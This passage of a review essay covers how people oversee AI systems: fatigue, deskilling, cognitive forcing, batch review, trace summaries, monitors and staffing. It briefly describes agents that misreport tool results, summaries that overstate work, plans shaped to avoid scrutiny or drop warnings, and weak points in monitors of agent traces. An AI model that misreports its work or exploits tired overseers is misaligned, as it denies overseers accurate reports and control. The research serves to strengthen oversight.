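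News reports often put these figures next to others that come from a different comparison. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that people with brain fry made 39% more major errors and had 33% more decision fatigue than people without it, and that 34% of them intended to leave their employer, against 25% of those without it. The Decoder's figures compare people who did and did not report brain fry, so they don't show that people with heavy oversight duties make 39% more errors.

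The workers estimated their own errors, so the estimates leave out any they didn't notice. Tired workers may make more mistakes, or they may make the same number and judge themselves more harshly.

The question about brain fry was whether workers had ever had mental fatigue "that results from" excessive use or oversight of AI. To answer, they had to judge what had caused their tiredness. A marketer with a headache after a ten-hour day can't easily tell whether the AI tools or the long hours caused it. Because the question said "ever", one bad afternoon counted the same as six months of exhaustion, so the 14% figure doesn't show whether fatigue builds up over time.

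A survey taken once can't establish causation. People who oversee several AI tools may also have more responsibility, tighter deadlines and longer hours than their colleagues, any of which could explain a 12% difference in fatigue. Bedard and colleagues write that brain fry "can increase employee errors", which is a stronger claim than such a survey can support. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

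Some findings suggest that the kind of work matters more than the presence of AI. Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores. Burnout lasts longer than brain fry and involves exhaustion and negative feelings about work in general. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a review of studies that used established workload questionnaires, found a similar contrast among clinicians. Software that writes up consultations tended to be associated with less effort and exhaustion, while tools that interpret scans or recommend decisions sometimes added to the workload. Clinicians have to weigh a recommendation against their own opinion, whereas a drafted consultation note mainly saves them typing. The review rates this evidence as limited and uncertain.

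Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley followed a 200-person technology company for eight months. They found that AI tools increased employees' workload, which later led to more burnout (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). The study looked at work with AI in general, and the staff were not specifically overseers.

### Accountability and heavier checking

Responsibility for the result may explain part of the strain. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a 1,200-employee Danish software company about a year after it began introducing AI tools. The company supplies systems for health services, taxation and government, where a fault can have legal or safety consequences.

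All ten software engineers in the study described anxiety about answering for AI-written code, and seven said that AI had made their work more mentally demanding. One said, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong." Before an engineer can vouch for AI-written code, she has to work out why each line is there, which she would already know if she had written it herself. Another engineer read the AI's output "line by line" for this reason, and a third said the work would go much faster if engineers weren't responsible for the result.

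The company's rules made this harder. The company was still writing a full AI policy and trusted staff to use their judgement. Engineers who didn't know what the rules allowed had to decide for themselves whether a use of AI was safe and lawful, as well as whether the code worked. Some avoided using AI for fear of breaking a rule.

Other studies of software work describe the same tiredness. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), one participant said reviewing and debugging AI-generated code was often more exhausting than writing it from scratch, although some participants reported no difficult experiences. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes repeated prompting as a source of fatigue. An engineer who asks for three revisions before accepting a piece of code has to evaluate four versions of it.

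Accountability could help against approval fatigue, since someone who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to read before approving. But the Danish engineers described their checking in interviews, and nobody measured how thorough it was or how many faults it caught. The interviews also can't show whether an engineer who reads every line in the first year still does so in the third. Participants signed up through the director of the company's AI programme, who knew which employees had taken part, and this may have affected who volunteered and what they said.

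None of the three software testers reported a heavier mental load, and one said she enjoyed working with AI because it found gaps in her tests. Alami and colleagues suggest that the drawbacks are greater where AI takes over the work in which people use their expertise. Engineers lost some of the coding they were proud of, while testers had always examined other people's work. Professional auditors may be more like the testers in this respect, but three testers are too few to rely on.

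Reading and writing violent or hateful material also distresses chatbot testers, who may need psychological support even if their workload is light.

### How automation removes practice

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can weaken skills that operators still need. An operator who controls an industrial process by hand learns how it responds by correcting small deviations all day. Once automation makes those corrections, she no longer gets that practice, but her employer still expects her to take over when the automation fails. She then needs more skill than before, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

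The same could happen to a developer. Suppose she used to repair ten database faults a month, and an agent now repairs 99 out of every 100. She gets one about every ten months, and it is probably harder than the ones she used to see, because the agent has already failed at it. If she reviews the agent's repairs, she still practises reading code, but not working out what is wrong from a vague complaint, which she will have to do when the agent can't.

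Staff at the Danish company worried about losing their skills. One engineer wondered whether they would still be good at programming if they lost access to AI. A test manager feared that engineers could lose so much skill that they would be unable even to review AI-generated work. Several engineers regularly wrote code by hand to keep their skills. These worries are experienced people's predictions about themselves and their colleagues, and the researchers did not test anyone's ability.

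### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software after it had become part of their routine.

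*Augmentation or erosion?* compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

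According to The Hospitalist, a medical publication, each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the decline appeared at several centres and in most of the doctors. The researchers took this as a sign of a real change in behaviour. They were surprised that the fall was steeper at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could explain some of that pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will often do less well in the next three, but it wouldn't explain why detection fell overall.

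Critics offered other explanations for the overall fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or with less time for each patient. New technology also tends to change how a department works in other ways, which the study did not measure. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Another commentator, Allan Tucker, pointed out that the study covered only one AI system.

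Lost skill and changed habit would lower a doctor's detection rate in the same way, but they may need different remedies. If she can no longer recognise a small adenoma, she may need retraining. If she has stopped searching the edges of the screen because the software usually does it, she may only need to notice this and search as she used to.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more:

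| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started.

A result like this can mean that the study was too small, so the range of plausible effects matters. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. In Norway, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the 31% estimated in Poland, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

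The two studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian researchers counted polyps by size, while the Polish researchers counted adenomas. The Polish doctors worked without AI while their centres were also using it routinely, so they may have kept habits formed with it. The Norwegian researchers removed the software altogether. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the final phase. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so Pedersen and colleagues can't be dismissed as rivals defending the technology.

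Together, the studies show that unaided detection can decline, but does not always. The doctors in them used AI in their own work. An overseer also needs to be able to find problems unaided when the system misses them, but may practise this more or less often than the doctors did.

### Whether oversight erodes the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put their thesis in four words: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Their reasoning runs as follows:

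1. Overseeing an agent takes knowledge of the subject, critical judgement and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing.
2. People who hand work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and solve problems, so these abilities weaken. Beginners may never acquire them.
3. A person whose abilities have weakened approves the agent's plans more readily, especially when they are fluent.
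4. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage scrutiny. This weakens oversight further.

The last step can happen without the developer intending it, whenever users approve a plan for reasons other than correctness. Suppose an agent writes two versions of a plan to delete old customer files, and only one says that the agent could not verify the backup. If tired users approve the shorter version more often, training on their approvals will favour leaving out the warning.

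Mitchell and colleagues discuss an objection to the thesis. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn to work with agents too. On this view, the harmful effects are modest and will shrink with experience, so designers who treat them as permanent will be designing for a short-lived problem.

They give three replies. First, overseeing an agent is much more demanding than using a search engine, because the person has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan while it runs, rather than judge a list of results. Second, people already report that their attention and thinking have suffered, and a study of brain activity found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, and some improvements make failures harder to catch. For example, better reasoning can increase an agent's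 tendency to invent tools or misreport what they returned.

The first reply shows that overseeing an agent is difficult, but people do learn difficult jobs. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new ones. This may be a sign that people learn to oversee it, although nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

The second reply has a similar gap. Someone who expects people to adapt to a tool would also expect new users to report fatigue. The brain study looked at people writing essays rather than overseeing agents, and the weaker connectivity may mean only that they did less of the writing.

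The point about speed is the most persuasive. One engineer at the Danish company asked how to establish a consistent way of working when the tools kept changing. An overseer who has spent six months learning where a model fails may have to start again when a new one replaces it. But the new model may make fewer mistakes, so slow adaptation doesn't by itself show that oversight is getting worse.

Few studies could settle the disagreement, because most measure people only once. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (2026), a systematic review, found too little long-term research to show whether workers go through an initial shock, adjust and then master the technology. Both the optimistic and pessimistic predictions therefore remain unproven. The tutors are slight evidence against relying on experience alone, since few of them felt more capable with practice until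 they got feedback and a new interface.

There is little direct evidence for the thesis, though few people dispute that good oversight takes knowledge and judgement. Experiments show that people accept wrong suggestions from machines, but they mostly compare people with and without advice over an hour or two. They don't follow the same people for months to see whether they become easier to mislead. The Polish study measured loss of skill most directly, but the Norwegian trial did not confirm its finding. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility. They cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them, which makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that tired overseers have trained an agent to avoid scrutiny.

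The evidence also concerns using AI more than overseeing it. A developer who gives her programming to an agent and then approves its work does both, but an auditor who looks for faults in a system that does someone else's job is only overseeing it. The auditor practises finding faults and may well get better at it, though she could still lose touch with the subject if she stops working in it. Loss of skill is therefore more plausible for the developer than for the auditor.

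Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how overseeing AI agents for months affects a person's ability to catch faults. Researchers could plant faults in agents' work and count how many each overseer catches before starting the job and again after six months. They could then compare the overseers with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

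## Tools and interfaces that lighten the work

A new interface made reviewing more bearable for the tutors, but they still had to read the same kind of logs. Other aids are meant to reduce the mental work itself. Some structure an auditor's search so that she has less to plan and remember, some stop a machine's answer from shaping her judgement too early, and some cut the amount she has to read. Each also adds work, which can offset the work it removes.

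### Breaking an open-ended search into steps

Someone auditing an image generator can type any prompt, so it is hard to know where to start, what she has covered and when a few odd pictures amount to a finding. The *WeAudit* platform splits the task into six steps, which take users through investigating a model, deliberating about what they found and reporting it. Each step gives the auditor a narrower question to answer than whether the model is biased. If she asks for pictures of nurses and gets only women, she might try doctors and cleaners, discuss with other users whether the pattern is harmful, and then write it up.

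The researchers had 45 students use the platform for three weeks to audit Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and interviewed ten practitioners who work on generative AI. The students filed 164 reports, between three and four each, and tried about five sets of prompts for every report. These counts show that beginners could keep auditing with the platform's support, but they don't measure how tiring the students found the work or how many harms they missed.

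The platform also creates work for the people who receive the reports, because they have to verify the unclear ones. If a quarter of the 164 reports took 20 minutes each to verify, that would add almost 14 hours.

Beginners may need the most help with measurement. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) reports on design workshops about two health-related AI applications, held with people who had no AI expertise. The participants were good at identifying possible effects, including some missing from existing lists of AI harms, but needed help working out how to measure them.

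### How a tool influences what people find

*Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues, 2026) compared three interfaces for finding gender bias in a model that writes captions for images. The 60 participants were not experts. One group had a basic interface, another could also cover up parts of an image, and another could also filter the captions by the words in them. Everyone worked with the same 80 images, which the researchers chose to bring out gender bias about occupations.

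An auditor can test what caused a caption by covering part of the image. If the model writes "a woman cooking" and switches to "a man cooking" when she covers the apron, the apron was influencing the caption. Filtering lets her look for patterns across images, such as by comparing all the captions that contain "woman" with all those that contain "man". Participants who could cover parts of images tested visual details and context closely, while filtering revealed broader differences in how the model described men and women.

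An auditor who has only one of these tools may therefore report mainly the kind of bias it makes easy to see, and nothing on her screen would show that she had missed another kind. Mohammadzadeh, whose thesis *Construction of Model Behavior by Novices through Interaction with Machine Learning* includes the experiment, reports that the tools also influenced how participants became confident in their interpretations. Giving an auditor both tools would widen her search, but she would have to learn two methods and reconcile more results.

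### When structure adds to the load

*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate tool for auditing image generators. It draws a scene graph, a branching diagram of what the images contain. For a prompt about a doctor, the diagram might have a "doctor" branch with smaller branches for gender and clothing, and a bar chart showing how many of the doctors are men. A language model suggests new prompts and new criteria to check, and software labels the images.

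Twenty students and four experienced auditors each used three versions of the tool for 15 minutes at a time. Everyone started with a plain version and finished with the full one. In between, half had the scene graph without the suggestions, and the other half had the suggestions without the scene graph. At the end, they rated the workload of each version on the NASA-TLX.

The suggestions alone clearly reduced mental demand compared with the plain version. The scene graph alone did not, and the median mental demand rating was slightly higher with it. Some participants liked the overview it gave, while others found it overwhelming or felt pressured to follow it. Participants rated their own performance higher with the full tool, but the drop in mental demand was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

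The suggestions probably did help. Practice might have made the second version feel easier, since nobody used it first, but the people with the scene graph had just as much practice and did not report that the work felt easier.

Participants may have found the work easier because they did less of the thinking. AI wrote 87% of the criteria they used with the suggestions alone, and 78% with the full tool. Many participants noticed mistakes in the automatic labels, but only about half tried to correct them. They also explored more prompts with the full tool but saved fewer charts and images as evidence for each prompt, 0.8 compared with 1.2 in the plain version.

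Automatic labels also need checking. Before building the tool, the researchers interviewed five people with auditing experience. One had generated about 300 images and used an AI model to describe the people in them. Another said such tools work only about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 30 of the 300 labels would be wrong, and the auditor would have to look at the images again to find the errors.

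### Committing to an answer first

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted it to advice from AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed results from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, and then picked a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

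Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs:

- They gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.
- They saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The three designs did about equally well, so the researchers mainly report them together:

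| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| How difficult the task felt (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| How complex the system seemed (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people who had never seen the AI's advice still did much better on the same meals. Forcing did not significantly change accuracy across all the meals. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. An overseer might accept that trade-off because her job is to catch errors, but it doesn't help someone who just wants as many right answers as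 possible.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people dislike the designs that protect them most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. With forcing, average ratings were only slightly lower for trust in the AI and willingness to use the system often, and neither difference was statistically significant. The claim rests instead on a correlation, since people who gave lower ratings tended to do better when the AI was wrong. They may have done better because an annoying design made them think, or they may have caught the AI's mistakes and then reasonably trusted and liked it less.

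The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its substitute right in 11% of cases with forcing, up from 2%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests.

A 30-second wait before each of 200 verdicts adds an hour and 40 minutes. Recording an independent answer first takes even longer because the reviewer has to read the whole item, and the software may have been introduced to save her that reading. She could limit this to a random sample and cases where a mistake would be serious. Mitchell and colleagues point out that recording her view first also provides data for later analysis. With both answers on file, an organisation could calculate how much weight its reviewers give the machine's advice.

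### Questioning the plan

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking overseers questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption their approval rests on. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such questions with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Some participants answered short questions about the plan before reviewing the draft and judging whether it was ready to use.

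One set of questions was about the plan's hidden assumptions. A plan for summarising product reviews might assume, for example, that old reviews matter as much as recent ones. Another set was about how the result would change if a key step were different. Some participants answered both sets, and others answered none.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing cognitive load. Adding the "what if" questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm, yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. A company that chose between these designs based on staff preference would probably pick the less effective one.

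Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Making someone pause may help little if she lacks the knowledge to judge the case or has no independent evidence to examine. Most of this research also covers single decisions, while an overseer may answer hundreds of requests from the same agent. If the same question about assumptions appeared every time, she might start answering it as automatically as she clicks "approve".

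### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A system can avoid anchoring a reviewer on its verdict by not offering one. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a person names the explanations she is considering and the system gives evidence for and against each, without recommending any.

An auditor might find that a hiring tool gives low scores to applicants from one district. She suspects that the tool uses their postcodes, but these applicants may have less experience. The system could show her that scores fall when only the postcode changes. If a tool that uses postcodes would produce such a fall 80% of the time, and one that doesn't would produce it by chance 10% of the time, the result favours the postcode explanation by 8 to 1. She still has to draw a conclusion, but she no longer has to gather the evidence or remember which result bears on which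 explanation.

In a 2024 study by Thao Le, Miller and colleagues, people who got evidence about each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less, though they were slightly more likely to neglect it when it was right. In Google DeepMind's experiment on checking AI-written sentences, evidence without a verdict also helped, but a pair of opposing arguments did not. A reviewer can check quotations from a source, but two fluent arguments may just leave her doubting both.

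Under Miller's proposal, the auditor has to come up with the hypotheses herself. If the tool is misreading a certificate common in that district and she never thinks of this, even thorough evidence about postcodes and experience won't lead her to it. A system could suggest hypotheses, but then she might anchor on its list. She also has to trust the system not to leave out evidence that matters.

### Reviewing related actions together

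Oversight is also easier when the overseer has to make judgements less often. An agent that renames a field in a company's software might change 40 files and ask for approval 40 times. Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. If the overseer needs 15 seconds to remember what the agent is doing each time it asks, one review instead of 40 saves her almost ten minutes. She can also compare the changes, which is hard when they arrive one at a time.

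Grouping an AI agent's code changes into batches gives a reviewer more to read at once. After 39 identical renaming changes, she may skim the fortieth, which may also remove a password check. Software could fold the identical changes into one line and display the exception separately. Someone also has to decide what belongs in a batch. If the agent mixes the renaming with an unrelated repair, the reviewer has to keep two purposes in mind and may approve both because one looks fine.

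Batch review comes after the work, so it suits changes that are easy to undo. An agent that deletes records or sends emails needs a separate check before it acts. It's also unclear how much a better review schedule improves the reviewing itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

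### Summaries that lead back to the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. When the display listed every step, participants felt overwhelmed and missed errors. Summarising groups of steps shortened the record but could hide errors visible in the full list.

The researchers then designed a display to help people navigate the details. It was hard to learn, and it made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. People who feel sure they have checked the work have little reason to look again, so a clearer display can make oversight worse even if they understand more of what they read.

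Linking each line of a summary to the record behind it makes the summary easier to check. In the database example, the agent might write in its summary that it "compared the two tables". If that line links to step 19, the overseer can see in a few seconds that the comparison timed out, without searching the trace.

Links from a summary to the trace help a reviewer find false statements but not omissions, because a missing line has no link to follow. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the trace, and could pick ten consequential steps and check whether the summary accounts for them. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular audits that compare summaries with the raw logs, which would let an organisation judge how far to trust the summaries. These checks use up some of the time that summaries save.

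Another approach is to have software pick out the few decisions a person should verify. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a test of this, FeedbackTrace, built from real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. A monitor receives the record up to the objection and has to identify the decision that needed the user's confirmation. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user may have wanted to keep. For each session, the researchers marked the smallest set of steps a person would need to see to judge the decision.

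If a monitor could do this reliably, an overseer might read four relevant steps instead of 400. But FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that users objected to, so a monitor could score well on it and still miss the kinds of mistakes that users don't notice, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with. The overseer would have to read some unflagged material occasionally to check whether the monitor is missing them.

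### Automatic checks

Some properties of an agent's work can be checked without human judgement, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend having software check these before a person reviews the rest. In the database example, the overseer had to notice that two record counts, reported several steps apart, differed by three. A program could compare the counts and block the deletion until they matched.

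Somebody has to think of the check, write it and keep it up to date. It also covers only what its author specified. If the agent lost three records and copied three others twice, a check that compares record counts would pass even though three customers had disappeared. A better check would compare the records themselves. An overseer who sees a green tick beside "records verified" needs to know which check was run.

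Software can also extend a person's judgement to cases she hasn't seen. *End-User Audits* (2022) presented IndieLabel, a tool for people who want to audit a large system but can't label thousands of its outputs by hand. The user labels a few examples, and the tool predicts how she would label the others. It bases its predictions on the labels of many individual people in the system's training data, much as a film service bases recommendations on other viewers' ratings. This saves a great deal of labelling, but she has to check a sample of the predictions, especially if few people in the training data share her views.

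### What a proof checker leaves to the reviewer

An AI's mathematical proof may run to thousands of lines and use methods that no mathematician would have chosen. In an ordinary review, someone has to follow all of it. Formal proof checking automates this work. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the reviewer doesn't need to read the AI's reasoning or understand how it found the proof.

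She still has to check that the formal statement matches what she meant. Suppose she wanted a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The formal statement is that for every number N, there are primes p and q, both greater than N, that differ by at most 2. Lean accepts the AI's proof. But the statement doesn't require p and q to be different, so they can be the same prime, with a difference of 0. The AI has proved only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved over 2,000 years ago.

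The proof is correct, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the problem. The reviewer has to notice that "differ by at most 2" is weaker than "differ by 2". She also has to check the definitions the statement relies on, and look at Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof in case the AI added its own assumption. This may leave her with 30 lines to read instead of 5,000, but she has to understand both the mathematics and Lean's notation to read them properly.

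Few of the questions that auditors face can be settled this way. Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as success before anyone attempts a proof. Nobody has a comparable definition of a condescending reply or a hint that gives too much away. Software can enforce some narrower rules. If it blocks an agent from sending files to any address outside an approved list, the overseer no longer has to watch for such transfers. She still has to decide which addresses belong on the list, and whether files sent to an approved address could be forwarded to someone else.

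### Whether better tools are enough

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that poor oversight is mainly a tooling problem, which better explanations, clearer reasoning traces and fuller logs will solve. Several of their own proposals, including batch review, are tools. But they argue that tools aren't enough. People rarely study every detail of an explanation, and the explanation may be wrong or anchor the reader's judgment. They also argue that using AI weakens the abilities people need to judge explanations, though the evidence for that is thin. No interface fully solves the fatigue of long sessions or gives an overseer expertise that she lacks.

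The objection is strongest where a tool removes a task altogether. An overseer can't get tired of comparing record counts if software does it, and fewer approval requests should mean less approval fatigue. The reply is more convincing for the work that remains, because once software has handled the routine cases, a person gets the ambiguous ones, which usually take more concentration and more knowledge of the subject. A reviewer at the end of a ten-hour day could easily miss that p and q might be the same prime, and one who doesn't know what a prime number is would miss it even when rested.

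## Staffing, training and limits on workload

A reviewer who can't concentrate after ten hours needs a shorter day, and her employer then needs more reviewers or less material to review. If a company's AI system produces 2,000 items a day for review and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes 100 hours. If each reviewer can read attentively for five hours a day, the company needs 20 reviewers.

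The company could instead use software to rank the items by risk and send people only the riskiest tenth. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 items contain a serious failure and that the filter puts 16 of them in that tenth:

| What people read | Items | Hours | Reviewers | Failures that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| The riskiest tenth | 200 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
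| The riskiest tenth and 100 random others | 300 | 15 | 3 | 16.2 on average |

The two reviewers may find it easier to stay alert, because 8% of what they read is bad instead of 1%. But four failures a day now go unseen, and the company has no way of knowing. A third reviewer who reads 100 of the unflagged items a day would find one of these failures only every four or five days, so her work is mainly useful for checking the filter. After 20 working days she would have found about four failures in 2,000 unflagged items, enough to show that the filter misses some.

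Breast screening is a real case for comparison. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that large trials suggest AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% in some kinds of screening with no meaningful loss of detection. The same cut would take the invented company from 20 reviewers to 12, not to two. Researchers can also count many of the cancers that screening misses, because patients later develop symptoms, whereas an unfair rejection by a hiring tool may never be discovered.

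### Routing by risk and workload

Sending people a fixed tenth assumes that they can always handle the same amount. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the amount to the reviewer's current workload. Its example is a sailor on a submarine who helps operate the combat system and watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly 1,000 devices. Many of the alerts are trivial or concern faults that the crew can't fix at sea, so the sailor learns to ignore them.

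The proposed system would estimate the sailor's workload from data that the submarine already records. More than 15 vessels or other contacts to track, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, or a torpedo in the water would each count as high load. The system would separately estimate exposure, the chance that current outside connections could produce a real cyberattack. It would then choose one of four actions for each alert:

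- deal with it automatically and log it;
- show the sailor only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning;
- show the sailor all of the reasoning;
- pass it to experts on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

The sailor sees fewer low-value alerts when workload is high and more when exposure to cyberattack is high. During a routine communications window, the sailor has time and a cyberattack is more likely, so more alerts are shown. While the crew is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, minor alerts are delayed.

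Conklin and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements of how well anyone reviews alerts. Their central hypothesis is that data about the submarine can predict a drop in the quality of human review, and they say the thresholds still need calibration. Nobody has tested whether sailors would catch more attacks with this design than with one based on risk alone.

The design could also make complacency worse, as its authors acknowledge. The more alerts the system handles while the sailor is busy, the more the sailor may get used to accepting its decisions. The design therefore requires a log of every hidden alert and regular forced reviews, in which the sailor judges a sample of cases.

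### Monitoring the reviewers

An office version of the submarine system might count how many agents a developer is running and how long she has worked without a break. Laboratory systems can estimate workload with over 90% accuracy, but they rely on eye trackers and sensors worn on the body. Workplace data are less intrusive but less informative about individuals, so the submarine system would give the same estimate for a rested sailor and one who had slept three hours.

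An employer would learn more by tracking each person's review times, refusals and missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this but warn that it amounts to workplace surveillance, because managers may later use the data in performance evaluations. They also mention Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score. If a company treats any review under a minute as careless, a reviewer can improve her recorded times without reading more carefully by leaving each item open for a minute while she does something else.

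Collecting data only for a whole team gives managers less to misuse, but it can't show who needs a break.

### Breaks

European rules require airport security officers to rest or change tasks after inspecting X-ray images for 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions with 41 officers on ordinary shifts. For four months, 22 officers could continue for up to an hour, while the other 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups detected 85.5% and 85.7% of the fictitious weapons and other threats that software had added to the images.

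In the group with longer sessions, detection fell over time only when officers inspected images quickly. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study that found the same pattern. Among officers who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour.

The officers in the newer study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the results don't show that everyone can work for an hour. Differences between officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as session length, pace, time of day and date combined. A single limit will therefore be too strict for some people and too lenient for others.

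*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from 1.07 million women in England. The experts set their own pace and breaks. Over 200 consecutive cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, their cancer detection rate did not fall. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they recalled fewer healthy women. The researchers conclude that experts should be free to choose how long they work without a break.

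A Norwegian study they cite was less reassuring. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists gave 19% fewer false alarms but also detected 5% fewer cancers. Readers in both countries probably became more reluctant to flag anything as they went on, but this did more harm to detection in Norway. After a break, the English experts were again more willing to recall women. Breaks could therefore be useful for an overseer whose misses would be very harmful.

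Breaks may be worthwhile even when they don't improve detection. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had airport officers inspect simulated baggage for an hour. Those who rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes performed no better than those who worked straight through, but they reported less distress.

Nobody appears to have tested break schedules on people who oversee AI. An auditor who reads logs at her own pace works much like the mammogram readers, so there is little reason to impose a 20-minute limit on her. An overseer who watches several fast agents is more like the officers who had too many images, and a cap on the number of agents may help her more than an extra break.

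### Rotation and shared shifts

Airports often use rotation in place of rest, so studies of the 20-minute limit can't separate the effects of the two. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving overseers between different tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. The tutors' complaints about monotony suggest that variety would make the work more bearable. But an overseer who leaves an agent at step 200 takes with her what she knows about the first 200 steps, so it's better to rotate people between cases than during one.

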